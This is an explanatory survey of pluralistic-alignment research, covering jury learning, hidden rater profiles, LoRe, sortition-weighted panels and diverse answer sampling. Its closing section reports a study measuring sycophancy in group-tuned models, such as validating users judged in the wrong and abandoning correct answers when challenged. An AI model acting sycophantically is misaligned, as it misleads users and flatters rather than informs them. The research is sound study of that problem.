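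The demographic facts improved predictions in all five tasks when the model predicted how raters from the training data would label new texts. The ID number improved them much more, and adding the demographic facts to the ID made no substantial difference. An ID number contains no information about a person's background, so the model must have learned each rater's habits from that rater's labels in the training data. For raters who were absent from training, the ID and the demographic facts helped negligibly at most.

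Demographic facts had helped with familiar raters mainly by letting the model recognise individuals, rather than by teaching it what people of a certain age or race tend to think. Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of the four attributes with raters who shared a common one. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man in his late forties with no education beyond high school. The gains were largest for raters with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for those with common ones.

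This is a problem for using "the conservative rater" as a training target. Suppose six conservatives give a comment a toxicity score of 0 and four give it a 3. The average is 1.2, a score none of them gave, so a model that predicts it for every conservative is wrong about all ten. The average is still useful to a developer who only wants to know how conservatives as a whole would react.

The experiment did not include politics, however, and political identity may predict judgements better than age or education. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research on sexist texts in which raters' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics. They also cite a study that contradicts theirs, in which demographic facts helped more than IDs.

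### Predicting each juror

The dataset used in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) included raters' political affiliation. In it, 17,280 raters scored 107,620 social-media comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five raters for each comment. When the researchers reduced the scores to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

The method borrows from recommender systems, which predict what a subscriber will think of a film from their past ratings and those of similar people. A network combines numerical representations of the comment, the rater and the rater's groups, then predicts the score that rater would give. It can predict a score for every rater in the dataset, even on comments that none of them has seen.

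The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six liberals and six conservatives. The program draws raters who fit that description and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this with 100 different draws and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. The developer can change the jury without retraining the model, and can vary it by subject, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's rights.

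The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose it predicts that each liberal juror would score a comment 1.5 and each conservative 0.7, and that an average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury of six liberals and six conservatives averages 1.1, so the platform removes the comment. With seven conservatives and five liberals the average is 1.03, and with eight and four it is 0.97. Replacing two of the six liberals with conservatives would keep the comment up, and the person who wrote it could see how much the decision depended on the jury's politics.

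An ordinary classifier with no information about raters mispredicted an individual's score by 0.90 points on average. Adding each rater's political affiliation, gender, race, education, age, parenthood and the importance of religion to them reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding the rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. The group information therefore accounted for less than a third of the total improvement. Even that may overstate what the model learned about groups, because a combination of seven attributes can identify a single person as easily as an ID can.

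Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. These gave non-white people 2.9 times their share in the original data, and non-binary people 31.5 times theirs. The shares of liberals and conservatives did not change significantly. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual.

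Jury membership may not explain all these reversals, because the jury model also differs from the ordinary classifier in other ways. When both predicted the average score of the same ten raters, the jury model's error was 0.27 and the classifier's was 0.41. Using the same model to compare the moderators' juries with a jury in the dataset's original proportions would show how much membership mattered.

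### Inferring a hidden profile

Jury learning gives a verdict on an existing text, but tuning a language model to suit a particular person requires a reward for any answer the model might write. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer this reward from a handful of the person's choices, without asking for other information such as age or politics.

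An encoder network takes several preference pairs from the same person and estimates a range of plausible values for a hidden profile z, which is a short list of numbers. The range is wider when the person's choices reveal less. The reward model then scores each answer using the profile, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into probabilities as usual.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

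(average log-probability of the person's choices, given z) − (distance of the profile's range from a common distribution)

Without the second term, the encoder could give each rater an isolated code, and a new rater's code might fall in a region that the reward model wasn't trained on.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on two constructed users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest answer. With GPT-2 as the base, the method predicted their choices with 75% accuracy, against 50% for a single reward model. With four such users, the accuracies were 61% and 53%. But the researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so a single reward model could hardly beat chance in the two-user test. The results show that a few choices can reveal which type of user someone is, but not how much the method would help with real people,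 who agree about many answers.

Reward scores may vary widely under one profile and hardly at all under another. If one language model serves every profile, those with large rewards can dominate its training. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace an answer's reward with its average probability of beating other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1. This puts everyone's rewards on the same scale, but it does not measure how much each person cares.

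The range of plausible profiles also helps in choosing the next question. Only pairs that people disagree about help to narrow it. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later method that gives the profile more influence over the reward when its signal of the person's preferences is strong, and less when it is uncertain.

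### Mixing shared reward functions

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward functions that all raters share, and give each rater a set of weights, without using an encoder. A rater's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the answer's scores from the shared functions, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. They train the functions and weights together.

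Suppose two shared functions score answer A at 2 and 0, and answer B at 0 and 1. The table shows the results for two raters with different weights.

| Rater | Weights | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Second | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% |

The raters share the same two functions but favour opposite answers. Pooling equal numbers of their judgements would give A a win rate of about 58%. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, a model tuned on the pooled reward would write A about 95% of the time. A model tuned on the second rater's reward would write A about 2% of the time.

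Nobody decides in advance what each shared function rewards. One might reward brevity and another a cautious tone, or each might reward a mix of qualities with no common name. A developer therefore cannot simply look up a rater's weight on "conservatism".

For a newcomer, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the weights. Bose and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. They trained on 643 participants and treated another 643 as newcomers, with fewer than four training examples per person on average. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's choice correctly.

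| Method | Familiar raters | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The hidden-profile method did worse for newcomers than a single reward model that ignored individual differences, so personalisation can make results worse when data are scarce. LoRe beat the single model by ten percentage points. Its advantage was less stable in a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with 20 familiar raters and 20 newcomers who each supplied 50 comparisons. For newcomers, LoRe's lead was 6.2 points when each familiar rater supplied 100 comparisons, but only 2.4 points when each supplied 150. Part of the 6.2-point lead apparently arose because the single model had so little data.

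The rule against negative weights could matter in politics. Suppose one shared function rewards answers that favour gun control. LoRe can give a rater who opposes gun control a weight of zero on that function, but not a negative weight, so it can represent this rater's opposition only if another shared function rewards the opposite position.

These tests also measured only how well LoRe predicts choices between existing answers. Bose and colleagues propose generating new answers by combining LoRe with earlier methods that train one language model for each shared function and mix the models according to the user's weights. Checking the results would require asking the same people to judge the new answers, which is impossible with an old dataset.

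### A jury that can be brought up to date

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines LoRe's weights with a jury and adds a way to update the jury over time. A developer first learns the shared reward functions and the weights for many raters. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers, each juror's reward function ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions and fits their weights. The developer can then add them to the jury without retraining the language model or the shared reward functions.

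The proof of concept used simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman replaced the learned functions with six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She set each century's values by hand. For example, 75% of 16th-century raters were traditionalists who put great weight on authority and purity, while 70% of 21st-century raters were progressives who put negative weight on both. An AI model wrote candidate answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and juries of 30 voted on them.

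The fitted reward functions put between 86% and 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the simulated raters' true values. The four voting rules picked the same winner in seven cases out of nine when all jurors came from one century, but on only one question out of three when the jury mixed the three centuries. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite when the winner depended on first-place votes, and the 20th-century jury's favourite under the Borda and Copeland rules.

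A developer with a divided jury must therefore still choose how to combine the jurors' votes. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those votes to that juror's next choice. Adding a near-copy of an answer can change the outcome under the Borda rule but not under instant-runoff voting.

The experiment shows that the parts work together when raters' values are combinations of six known concerns. It is not evidence about how real opinions change, because the differences between the centuries were assumptions. It also did not test whether functions learned from current raters could describe future ones.

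Freedman does prove a limit on how far a jury can fall behind the population if the developer recruits new jurors in every round and keeps only those from the last n rounds. The gap between the jury's values and the population's is at most

(error in estimating jurors' values) + (sampling error) + (n − 1) × d / 2

where d is the most that the population's values can shift between rounds. If d is 0.02, keeping five rounds of jurors adds at most 0.04 to the gap, and keeping eleven adds at most 0.10. A longer window also provides more jurors, which reduces the sampling error.

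This guarantee covers only values that the fixed reward functions can express. If a new political issue divided people in a way that none of the functions captured, the measured gap could be tiny even though the jury did not represent the disagreement at all.

### Cheaper methods that use less information

All these methods require data showing which judgements came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, try to do without that data. They represent each option as a list of numbers and subtract the rejected option's list from the preferred one's. They then use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. A newcomer answers some questions, and the method weights each direction and each opposite direction by how well it predicts the answers.

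The researchers tested the method on simulated driving and robot control, not on language models. Each simulated user had a single goal, such as driving fast or opening a microwave. In the driving task, a single reward model predicted users' choices with 70.2% accuracy, while the method reached 78.7% without users' identities and 84.9% with them.

Predicting users' choices fairly well was not enough to train a robot to do what they wanted. In a kitchen with four possible tasks, the version without identities predicted 72% of choices, but a robot trained on its rewards completed the user's preferred task only 5% of the time. The version with identities predicted 78% of choices, and its robot succeeded 66% of the time. This is a reason for caution about LoRe's results, which measure only prediction.

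The method still cannot distinguish indifference from a political division when judgements are anonymous and pooled. Reversing someone's choice reverses the sign of the difference between two options, but does not change how much that difference adds to the overall spread. The directions therefore depend mostly on how the options differ, and very little on whether people disagree about them. The method can learn what a particular person wants only from that person's own answers.

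Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, leave the language model unchanged and adjust only its final scores. Their task is to label a tweet as left, centre or right in the way a particular rater would. From the model's internal representation of the tweet, they calculate a number s, for how far to shift the verdict to the right, and a number g, for how far to shift it to the centre. The new scores are

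- left: old score − s − g/2
- centre: old score + m × g
- right: old score + m × s − g/2

where m is a number between 0 and 1 that training also sets. Suppose the model scores a tweet at 2.0 for left, 1.0 for centre and 1.5 for right. If s is 0.6, g is 0.2 and m is 0.5, the new scores are 1.3, 1.1 and 1.7, so the label changes from left to right.

The unadjusted Qwen 2.5 labelled almost every tweet as left. The adjustment, trained on 20% of the labelled examples, raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 45% to 66% and Llama 3's from 47% to 67%. A smaller model that other researchers had fully trained for the task reached 62.5%.

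However, Xia and colleagues report results for twelve political topics and none for individual raters. They show that a small correction can bring a model closer to a dataset's labels, but they don't show that it can reproduce how a particular conservative or a particular liberal reads a tweet. Calculating s and g also takes two weights for every number in the model's internal representation, or thousands in models of this size. Fitting that many to one person's labels would probably take far more examples than fitting a few LoRe weights. The method also only changes which of three labels the model chooses, so it would not by itself make a written answer suit someone's politics.

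### Newcomers, privacy and the choice of jury

Demographic facts do little to predict a new user's judgements, so a system has to ask the user something or start from an average. A few answers may show that the user likes short replies without showing anything about their views on abortion. The developer could ask about politics directly, but many users would find that intrusive, and their answers would make it easier for the model to flatter them.

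When the number of questions is limited, researchers must also choose whom to ask. Ding and colleagues can give much more weight to people whose preferences are badly represented. In their main setting, if the training data's accuracy score is 0.7 for one person's preferences and 0.9 for another's, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for the first person.

Removing names from the data does not make the raters anonymous. In the study by Orlikowski and colleagues, a combination of four ordinary attributes was often unique to one rater. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could link such records to other data and recover private facts such as sexual orientation, which a developer may also want to know when assembling a diverse jury. They suggest telling raters of the risk and using differential privacy, which adds noise so that outsiders cannot tell whether a particular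 person's data are present. A hidden profile can be built without such facts, but it may still reveal a person's politics if their choices do.

In jury learning, the developer chooses the jury and can choose badly or in bad faith. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. They propose that companies publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try alternatives. Freedman similarly warns that juries and votes could make an unrepresentative system look democratic. Drawing jurors by quota from the population would limit the developer's discretion, although someone would still have to choose the quotas.

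The jurors have no control over how the system uses their predicted opinions. They never see the case, so unlike real jurors they can't hear evidence, argue or change their minds. The model's predictions are off by an average of 0.61 on a five-point scale, so some of the votes it predicts will be ones the juror would reject. A developer could check for this by regularly asking some of the jurors to judge recent cases, and by reporting the errors separately for liberals and conservatives.

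## Training on a panel that mirrors the population

Jury learning predicts how a balanced group of people would judge a text. A developer can instead balance the training data, by choosing or weighting raters to resemble the population in age, education and other characteristics, and then train a single model on their judgements. This removes the need to predict the opinions of jurors who haven't judged the text, but the developer can balance only the characteristics recorded for each rater.

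### Who rated the answers in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the public dataset on which Bose and colleagues later tested LoRe. The 1,500 participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online research. Each filled in a survey about themselves. The researchers then asked them to have six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something related to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived.

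Up to four of the 21 models answered a participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider labelled from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Nobody told participants what a good answer was, so written instructions like those that xAI and OpenAI gave their raters did not influence the ratings. The conversations covered subjects such as abortion, gender identity and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Even people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, differed in which answers they preferred.

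PRISM links every rating to the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status and country, but it doesn't record political affiliation. It includes samples meant to mirror the British and American populations. At first, the American sample had too many white and middle-aged people. Matching it more closely to the census on age, ethnicity and gender reduced it from 297 eligible participants to 230, and it still had too many white people.

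Kirk and colleagues used these samples to test how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew panels from the American sample, let each panel pick its favourite of the 21 models, and measured how much the wider sample liked that model. Panels of ten were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the wider sample rated poorly. The wider sample also liked the models picked by panels of 100 men less than those picked by mixed panels of the same size.

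Panels of 100 white people, however, appeared to choose better models for the sample as a whole than mixed panels did, but worse ones for non-white participants. Most of the sample was white, so the average could rise even if non-white participants were worse off. No panel could have pleased everyone, since participants put even the most popular model's answer first only 45% of the time when they compared it with other models' answers.

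### Quotas and a lottery

Citizens' assemblies, which advise on policy, often select members of the public by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a group that resembles the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to the 1,394 PRISM participants who gave usable ratings.

The quotas were set to match American adults on seven characteristics: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel could differ from its share of the population by up to a tenth of the population share, so a group that makes up 20% of adults needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could satisfy all the quotas had 145 members, which would give this group between 27 and 31 seats.

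Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, and choosing carelessly among them can leave some people with almost no chance of selection. Suppose a pool contains four young women, four older men, one older woman and one young man, and a panel of two must have one woman and one man, one of them young and the other older. Any of the young women can sit with any of the older men, which gives 16 panels, but the older woman can sit only with the young man, which gives only one more.

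| Rater | Chance if all 17 panels are equally likely | Chance under the fairest lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Each young woman | 24% | 20% |
| Each older man | 24% | 20% |
| The older woman | 6% | 20% |
| The young man | 6% | 20% |

The researchers used a procedure called LEXIMIN, which maximizes the smallest chance of selection, then the second smallest, and so on. In the example, it would choose the older woman and the young man together a fifth of the time. It also gives equal chances to people who match on all seven characteristics. Chances usually still differ between groups, because a group that makes up a smaller share of the raters than of the population has fewer people for each seat.

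The quotas apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of graduates even if every graduate on it is a man.

### One panel or a weighted pool

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel of 145 raters and discarded everyone else's judgements. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 raters but weighted each by their chance of selection. In both versions, a rater's total influence did not depend on how many preference pairs they had supplied.

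The two are closely related mathematically. Let Lᵢ be the average DPO loss on rater i's preference pairs, which is high when the model disagrees with that rater's choices. For a panel with k members,

panel loss = (1/k) × (sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members)

If rater i has a chance pᵢ of selection, they sit on that share of all the panels the lottery would draw in the long run. The average loss over those panels is therefore

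expected panel loss = (1/k) × (sum of pᵢ × Lᵢ over the whole pool)

Every panel has k seats, so the raters' chances of selection add up to k. The second formula is therefore an average of all the raters' losses, weighted by those chances. This is how the researchers define the Soft Panel's loss.

For example, suppose a pool has four graduates and two non-graduates, and a panel needs one of each. Each graduate has a one-in-four chance of selection and each non-graduate a one-in-two chance. A non-graduate therefore counts twice as much as a graduate in the weighted pool, so the two groups have equal influence overall.

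The equality applies to the loss of any given model, but training on one panel and on the weighted pool can produce different models. A model trained on a single panel can learn the peculiarities of those 145 people, which would largely average out over many panels.

### How the models scored

The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using DPO (β = 0.1). They compared the two panel methods with training on the whole PRISM pool and with training on PRISM's sample of 230 Americans.

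They scored the models against 75 principles from the public constitution that Americans had helped write for Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers randomly shuffled each time, which produced 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

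| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Average number of the four rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No tuning | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time and the American-sample model 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel model beat the full-pool model only 52.0% of the time. The models came out in the same order at all three sizes, and for the largest size the order didn't depend on the rule used to merge the rankings.

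Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of their panels grows with model size. The Soft Panel's lead over the full pool did grow, from 0.04 to 0.08 rivals beaten. But the Hard Panel's lead showed no steady trend, at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 for the three sizes.

### Why representation may not explain the gap

Most of the Hard Panel's gain probably came from something about training on those 145 people other than better representation of the population. The Soft Panel's loss is the average over all the panels the lottery could draw, so better representation should have given it most of the same gain. But the Hard Panel beat 0.45 more rivals on average than the Soft Panel, which beat only 0.08 more than the full pool.

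Repetition is one possible explanation for the ranking. Every model received the same number of training updates, which took the full-pool model through its pairs twice, the American-sample model about 12 times and the Hard Panel model about 20 times. The models that had repeated their data most therefore also ranked highest. The researchers retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed by about as much as the full-pool model's. The ranking stayed the same, so the size of the change does not explain it. Repetition still could, because the Hard Panel model still went through its data about 12 times and the American-sample model about seven times.

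The researchers don't report the obvious control, a model trained in the same way on 145 people drawn at random from the pool, without quotas. They also trained on only one Hard Panel, which may have produced a good result by chance. Their confidence interval for the 61.8% figure, 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects variation in the rankings, so a different panel could give a result outside it.

The Soft Panel's small advantage may also have a second source. In the full pool, every preference pair counted equally, so raters who supplied more pairs had more influence. The Soft Panel removed that difference and also applied the lottery's weights. Weighting all raters in the pool equally might have produced some or all of the two-point gain.

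Only 56 of the Hard Panel's 145 members were recruited in the United States, and 27 came from Britain. Yet the panel did better than a sample of 230 Americans at satisfying principles that Americans had written. This suggests that success did not depend on reproducing American opinion. A panel of mostly foreign raters can match the age and education of American adults without sharing their views on gun ownership.

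GPT-5.2 ranked the answers consistently across repeated attempts, but Americans might have ranked them differently. The principles had also won support from both opinion groups in the public vote, so a model could satisfy them without representing either side of a political dispute.

### What demographic quotas leave out

Because PRISM did not record raters' politics, Sana and colleagues could not set quotas for party. Quotas on education or age reduce a panel's political imbalance only to the extent that it comes from having too many people of a certain education level or age. They can't correct for conservative graduates being less likely than liberal graduates to sign up as raters.

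Suppose everyone is either liberal or conservative, and the developer sets quotas only for education.

| | Graduates | Liberals among graduates | Liberals among non-graduates | Liberals overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Pool of raters | 70% | 75% | 60% | 70.5% |
| Panel with education quotas | 40% | 75% | 60% | 66% |

The panel has exactly the right share of graduates but far too many liberals. Suppose 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives prefer answer A to answer B, as in the gun-control example, and the reference model writes both equally often. With β at 0.1, a model fully optimised on this panel would write A about 93% of the time. If the panel also matched the population's politics, the model would write A about 42% of the time.

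Something similar happened with real raters in Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues released alongside their survey of 15,000 people. It contains 233,319 comparisons by a separate group of 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers asked the recruitment company to match the demographics of AI users in each country, but parts of the resulting sample were badly skewed. For example, 69% of the Indian raters were men. Many people over 55 also needed help by video call to use the software.

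The researchers recruited more people from groups that were missing, then selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They also asked about politics but did not use the answers to balance the subsets. The table shows the results for the United States.

| Political orientation | All 672 American raters | Balanced subset of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Centrist | 24.6% | 23.7% |
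| Right-leaning | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Declined to say or rejected such labels | 25.9% | 28.0% |

Left-leaning raters outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one before balancing and by slightly more afterwards. The change may be due to chance, but balancing the panel's demographics did not make it politically balanced. A developer could add a political quota, since the dataset includes the necessary information. But only about 113 right-leaning Americans are available, so a panel split equally between left and right could have at most about 113 people from each side, and the other quotas would reduce that number further.

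### Answers that raters never see

Balancing a panel, even by politics, does not widen the range of answers raters choose from, and they can't show a preference for a kind of answer they never see. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covered two broad scales of values. One runs from religion, family and authority to reason and individual choice, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression, which includes tolerance and concern for the environment. For each prompt, participants chose among answers from each end of one scale, a balanced answer, and a Llama model's ordinary answer. People's preferences varied widely within every country, whereas the models mostly leaned secular and self-expressive, though some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

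The finding that the models matched only 41% of human preferences excludes every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. The researchers had a sound reason for excluding these cases, because the ordinary answer usually resembled one of the others and so gave one end of the scale two chances to win. But many participants liked the ordinary answer best even when offered a wider choice, so the 41% is not the share of people whom today's models satisfy.

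The lack of variety still matters for training. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge one set of four answers, and half of them prefer a traditional answer whenever they see one. In the researchers' tests, ordinary sampling produced a traditional answer in 15% of sets, so only about 75 of those 500 raters could express their preference. The other 425 would have to choose among answers that might all be too secular for them.

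Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM has the same limitation. Developers had already tuned its models to particular norms, so researchers cannot observe some groups' preferences. The sortition experiment changed whose ratings counted, but its raters had all judged answers from the same models.

Ordinary sampling draws each answer independently. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance of at least one in a set of four is

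1 − 0.96⁴ = 15%

and it would take 23 answers to raise that chance to 60%. Making the choice of words more random is no reliable solution, because a model can phrase the same values in many ways.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with only four answers by asking one model to write all four together and make them diverse. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can make the new one different. The instruction doesn't mention any particular values, but with it the share of sets containing an answer that stressed security also rose from 30% to 53%.

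The researchers then tested whether this variety helps training. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best expressed a given value. After tuning models on these choices, they used GPT-4o again to compare the tuned models with the originals. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B beat the original after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect.

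| Value the model was meant to learn | Ordinary sampling, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated sampling, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Security | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models gave at most a modest improvement over using one, because the models tend to express similar values. Asking a single model for varied answers worked much better, even for the secular and self-expressive values that models already favour. A model learns little about secular values from a set of four secular answers, because the preferred answer hardly differs from the rejected ones.

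GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn a consistent preference from the training data, but it does not show that religious people would prefer the model trained towards traditional values. The method also did not always help. When the researchers gave the 8B model ten examples in its prompt instead of tuning it, the diverse examples were less effective than PRISM's at moving it towards security. The researchers consider the benefit less firmly established than the problem, since they tested only these two scales. A model asked for diverse values may also leave out a view that matters to some raters.

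In Community Alignment, three of the four answers to each opening prompt came from this method and the fourth was an ordinary answer. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. In PRISM, people mostly wrote their own prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two groups disagree or asked about different things.

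### A match overall can hide a reversal

Even with a representative panel and a good range of answers, a developer can't judge the finished model only by whether its choices match the population's. The table shows the errors in Wu and Bodhwani's example, where a model swaps the views of two equally large groups.

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that choose A | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
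| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The distance here is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's answers to match the people's. Wu and Bodhwani present the example as a mathematical possibility, not as something they observed.

A complete reversal could occur only if the model gave different answers for different groups, for example because users mentioned their party or a researcher asked it to answer as a conservative would. A smaller error can go unnoticed even if the model answers every group the same way. If it chose A half the time for everybody, it would match the population perfectly, but the distance for each group would be 0.3.

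Checking each group separately would reveal both errors, if each group has enough people. If the 350 Americans in Community Alignment's balanced subset were a random sample and split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. For the roughly 51 right-leaning people among them, it would be about 14 points. A developer could easily detect a reversal from 80% to 20% in a group that small, but could miss a ten-point error.

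## Side effects of fitting a model to a group or a user

Tuning a model towards a group's opinions can also change its behaviour in ways that a comparison with the group's survey answers would not reveal. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tuned models towards 13 American groups and measured whether the models had become more sycophantic, meaning more willing to flatter or agree with users. A chatbot can also adapt to a single user without tuning, by drawing on earlier conversations. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton University tested how this affected ChatGPT's answers.

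### Turning a group's opinions into preference pairs

The groups, taken from OpinionQA, were Democrats and Republicans, men and women, three education groups, three income groups and three marital-status groups. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rewrote each survey question as a message a user might send to a chatbot. It also wrote replies arguing for each possible survey answer, and the researchers discarded any replies that hedged or refused.

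In each preference pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one. In the earlier invented example about gun laws, 40% of Republicans wanted the laws kept as they are and 30% wanted looser ones. The preferred reply in every Republican pair on that question would defend the current laws, and in some pairs the rejected reply would be one that 30% of Republicans agree with. The method discards all disagreement within a group, much as Törnberg and colleagues did with their simulated partisans.

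Zhao and colleagues trained only on questions for which the compared groups did not all have the same top answer. The Democratic and Republican versions of each model were trained on 28,170 pairs each, from the same 939 questions. They kept 265 other questions for testing.

They adapted four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to each group in three ways. The first was a persona prompt, which told the model at the start of every conversation that the user belonged to the group but left the model itself unchanged. The second was supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone, and the third was DPO on the full pairs.

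### Seven measures of sycophancy

| Measure | Material | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Posts about personal disputes | How strongly the reply affirms the author, from 1 to 5 |
| Framing | The same posts | How fully the reply accepts the author's account, from 1 to 5 |
| Indirectness | The same posts | How much the reply hedges, from 1 to 5 |
| Harmful sycophancy | Factual questions | Accuracy lost when the user doubts the right answer or suggests a wrong one |
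| Net sycophancy | The same questions | Average change in accuracy when the user states any belief, right or wrong |
| Abandoned answers | Factual questions, followed by "Are you sure?" | Share of questions on which a right answer becomes wrong |
| Accuracy drop | The same questions | Accuracy of the first answer minus accuracy of the last |

The posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where other users had judged the author to be in the wrong, so warm support for the author was hard to justify. They also screened out posts that revealed which groups the author belonged to. Three people who checked 120 of the remaining posts could infer the author's politics in only one. The factual questions contained no such clues. Any difference between the tuned Democratic and Republican models must therefore come from their training rather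 than from clues about the user.

The two measures based on "Are you sure?" can support opposite conclusions. Three of the four models became more accurate after the challenge, even though they gave up a right answer on roughly one question in ten.

### Unequal gains from equal data

On questions where two groups had different top answers, DPO models gave the highest probability to the replies for their own group's top answer 40.6% of the time. Models tuned towards another group ranked that answer highest 28.0% of the time, and untuned models 29.1%. Training therefore moved each model towards its own group's opinions, and not simply towards popular answers. The models did not write their own replies in this test, so it does not show how often a user would read the group's opinion.

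The table compares the parties using figures calculated from the published scores and averaged over the four models. Before adaptation, the models picked the Democrats' top answer on 40% of the test questions and the Republicans' on 35%.

| | Prompt: user is a Democrat | Prompt: user is a Republican | DPO on Democrats' answers | DPO on Republicans' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the party's top answer | 42% | 38% | 53% | 42% |
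| Validation, from 1 to 5 | 2.75 | 2.49 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| Right answers abandoned | 13% | 13% | 10% | 13% |

DPO improved the match with Democrats by about 13 percentage points and the match with Republicans by about 7, although both parties supplied the same number of pairs. The Democrats' gain was larger in all four models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models already leaned left, which made it harder to move them right. For example, suppose training triples the odds of a party's answer to a two-answer question. If that answer starts at 40%, it rises to 67% and becomes the more likely one, but if it starts at 20%, it rises only to 43%, which is still less than half.

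However, a better initial match did not always lead to larger gains. The untuned models matched men slightly better than women, but women gained about three times as much from DPO. The researchers did not test any explanation for either pattern. They caution that unequal gains do not by themselves show unfair treatment, because one group's answers may be further from the model's or less consistent with each other.

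Validation rose after models were tuned on Democrats' answers and fell by about as much after they were tuned on Republicans'. The rise appeared in three of the four models and the fall in all four. The gap between the two groups of tuned models was 0.27 points, which is small on a five-point scale, but the Democrat-tuned models scored higher each time the judging model rescored a fixed set of replies.

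The persona prompt, a single line about the user's party, produced almost the same gap in how warmly the models treated people (0.26 points), but it hardly changed how well the models matched either party's opinions.

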